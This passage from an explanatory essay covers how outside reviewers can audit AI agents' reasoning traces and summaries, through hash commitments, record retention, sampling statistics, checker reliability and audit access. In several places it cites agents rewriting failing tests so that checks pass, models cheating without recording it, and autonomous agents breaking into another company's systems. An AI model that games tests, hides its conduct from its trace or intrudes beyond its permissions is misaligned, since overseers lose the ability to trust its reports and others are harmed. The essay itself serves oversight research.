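
If the company deleted passage 7 before calculating the hash, the remaining trace would still match its commitment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit for text that a provider invents beforehand, and Bindschaedler and colleagues for events that never reach their recorder. They suggest running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make omissions harder, but they have not built this.

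The commitment also can't show that the trace truthfully describes how the model reached its answer. If a model cheated without writing about it, the trace would be genuine but contain no evidence of the cheating.

For the coding agent, the developer holds the changed files, which gives a reviewer some protection against both problems. If the files show an edited test that the trace does not mention, something is wrong with the trace. A refund decision leaves fewer records outside the company's control, although the customer may have a photograph of the parcel.

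An outsider who suspects that the company has swapped a record may need more than documents to check. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small prediction models. Extra data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model when the auditor was estimating how differently it treated two groups. But access to the model's internal workings was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. Language models are far more complicated, so these results are only suggestive for them.

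### Keeping the original without hoarding it

If the company loses the trace, the commitment proves only that some text once existed. But storing complete traces creates a privacy risk. This trace contains a customer's address and a working password, and an attacker who broke into the store would find similar details in millions of others. Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning out of their log partly for this reason. They also worried about intellectual property and about model providers forbidding customers to record reasoning, but those concerns apply more to a customer's log than to the provider's own.

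*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a draft internet standard for records of agents' work, with a field for encrypted reasoning. It recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, but warns that companies must balance this against the duty to hold as little personal data as possible. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a similar draft standard in which a hash links each entry to the previous one.

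A reviewer who samples traces every week needs only the sampled ones for the long term. The company could delete the rest sooner, as *IMMACULATE* suggests for records that no customer has asked to audit, unless the law requires longer storage. It would first have to give the reviewer time to draw the sample and customers time to raise a dispute.

Encryption can make deletion more precise. If each passage has its own independent key, the company can destroy the key to passage 1 when the customer asks it to erase her data, and keep the rest of the trace. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the system derives each event's key from a shared key, so the event stays recoverable as long as the shared key exists. They also do not promise that destroying keys would satisfy European privacy law.

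Developers who use Claude already hold an encrypted copy of each trace, which would help if Anthropic lost the original. The copy can't fully replace a commitment, because some common encryption methods do not guarantee that an encrypted text can be decrypted to only one original.

### How much a random sample can show

An outside reviewer cannot read everything. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, reports that a single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Even at half an hour each, 300 comparisons would take one person 150 hours, or about a month's work.

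Fortunately, 300 is enough to be useful. Suppose the reviewer counts a summary as a failure if it contains an unsupported statement or omits a material fact without a recorded reason. If 1% of all summaries were failures, each random check would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance of 300 clean checks in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This is just under 5%. So if the reviewer finds no failures in 300 random checks, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for a clean sample is to divide 3 by the number of checks. Other results work out as follows:

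| Random checks | Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits are the same for companies of any size, but a company that releases more summaries can release more faulty ones within them. At a million summaries a day, a company could have a failure rate just under 1% and still release almost 10,000 faulty ones daily.

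The arithmetic holds only if the company can neither predict nor influence the selection. FBI field offices could predict theirs. The company should publish its commitments first, and the reviewer should then choose from them using a random number that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw. A chosen trace that the company cannot produce counts as a failure.

A random sample is also likely to miss rare problems. If one trace in 1,000 involves an agent editing a failing test, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a trace. The reviewer should therefore draw separate samples from sessions in which an agent changed a test, sessions with refusals, and sessions with decisions about people. Three hundred clean checks in one of these groups would put the same 1% limit on that group.

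### When the checker is wrong

Reviewers will probably use models to get through long traces, and the company's own checks depend on models from the start, but models can be bad judges. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, the panel of models that judged security analyses labelled only four of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. When the researchers made the panel quote evidence from the code, it accepted almost none of the analyses as correct.

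Missed failures weaken the sampling result. Finding no failures in 300 checks puts the true rate below about 1% if the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer recognises only four in 34, or about 12%, the limit rises to about 8.5% (1% ÷ (4/34)). Comparing a summary with a trace is probably easier than judging a security analysis, and newer models should do better, but checkers may still miss some failures.

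The reviewer can measure what share of omissions the checker catches by taking 100 good summaries, deleting one material fact from each and mixing them into the pile. Human checkers need the same test, since two experts who judged the same security analyses agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some disputes about material facts will have no clear answer, and the reviewer should publish how many.

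### The terms for an outside reviewer

Companies have given outsiders much less access and independence than this procedure needs. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A reviewer of summaries would need to choose the traces, define a failure and publish the number of failures without the company's approval.

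*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system in which accredited auditors get secure access to confidential material and disclose their financial ties. The public could receive a redacted or summarised report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator received the full one. The paper describes four levels of assurance and says the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which a review that relies on traces supplied by the company does not reach.

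A company worried about copying might prefer the arrangement in *TRUST* (2025), which splits a trace among many auditors so that none of them can rebuild it. This could work for checking support, because an auditor needs only passage 4 to see that 30 seconds was a guess, but it works badly for checking coverage. An auditor who received only passage 8 would confirm that all 12 tests passed without knowing that the agent had rewritten one of them. At least one reviewer therefore has to read the whole trace, under a contract that penalizes copying it.

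The published result should be narrow enough to be true. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight* recommends that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should list which links in the argument they tested and which they assumed. For the shop's coding agent, a reviewer might write:

> We compared 300 randomly chosen summaries from November with their traces and found no unsupported statements or unexplained material omissions. In a separate test, we caught 90 of 100 planted omissions. We assumed that the company gave us complete traces and that they reflect how the model reached its results.

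The result would apply only to the models in use that month. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit finding lapse when the facts it depends on change, so the company would need a new sample each time it replaced the summariser or the agent.
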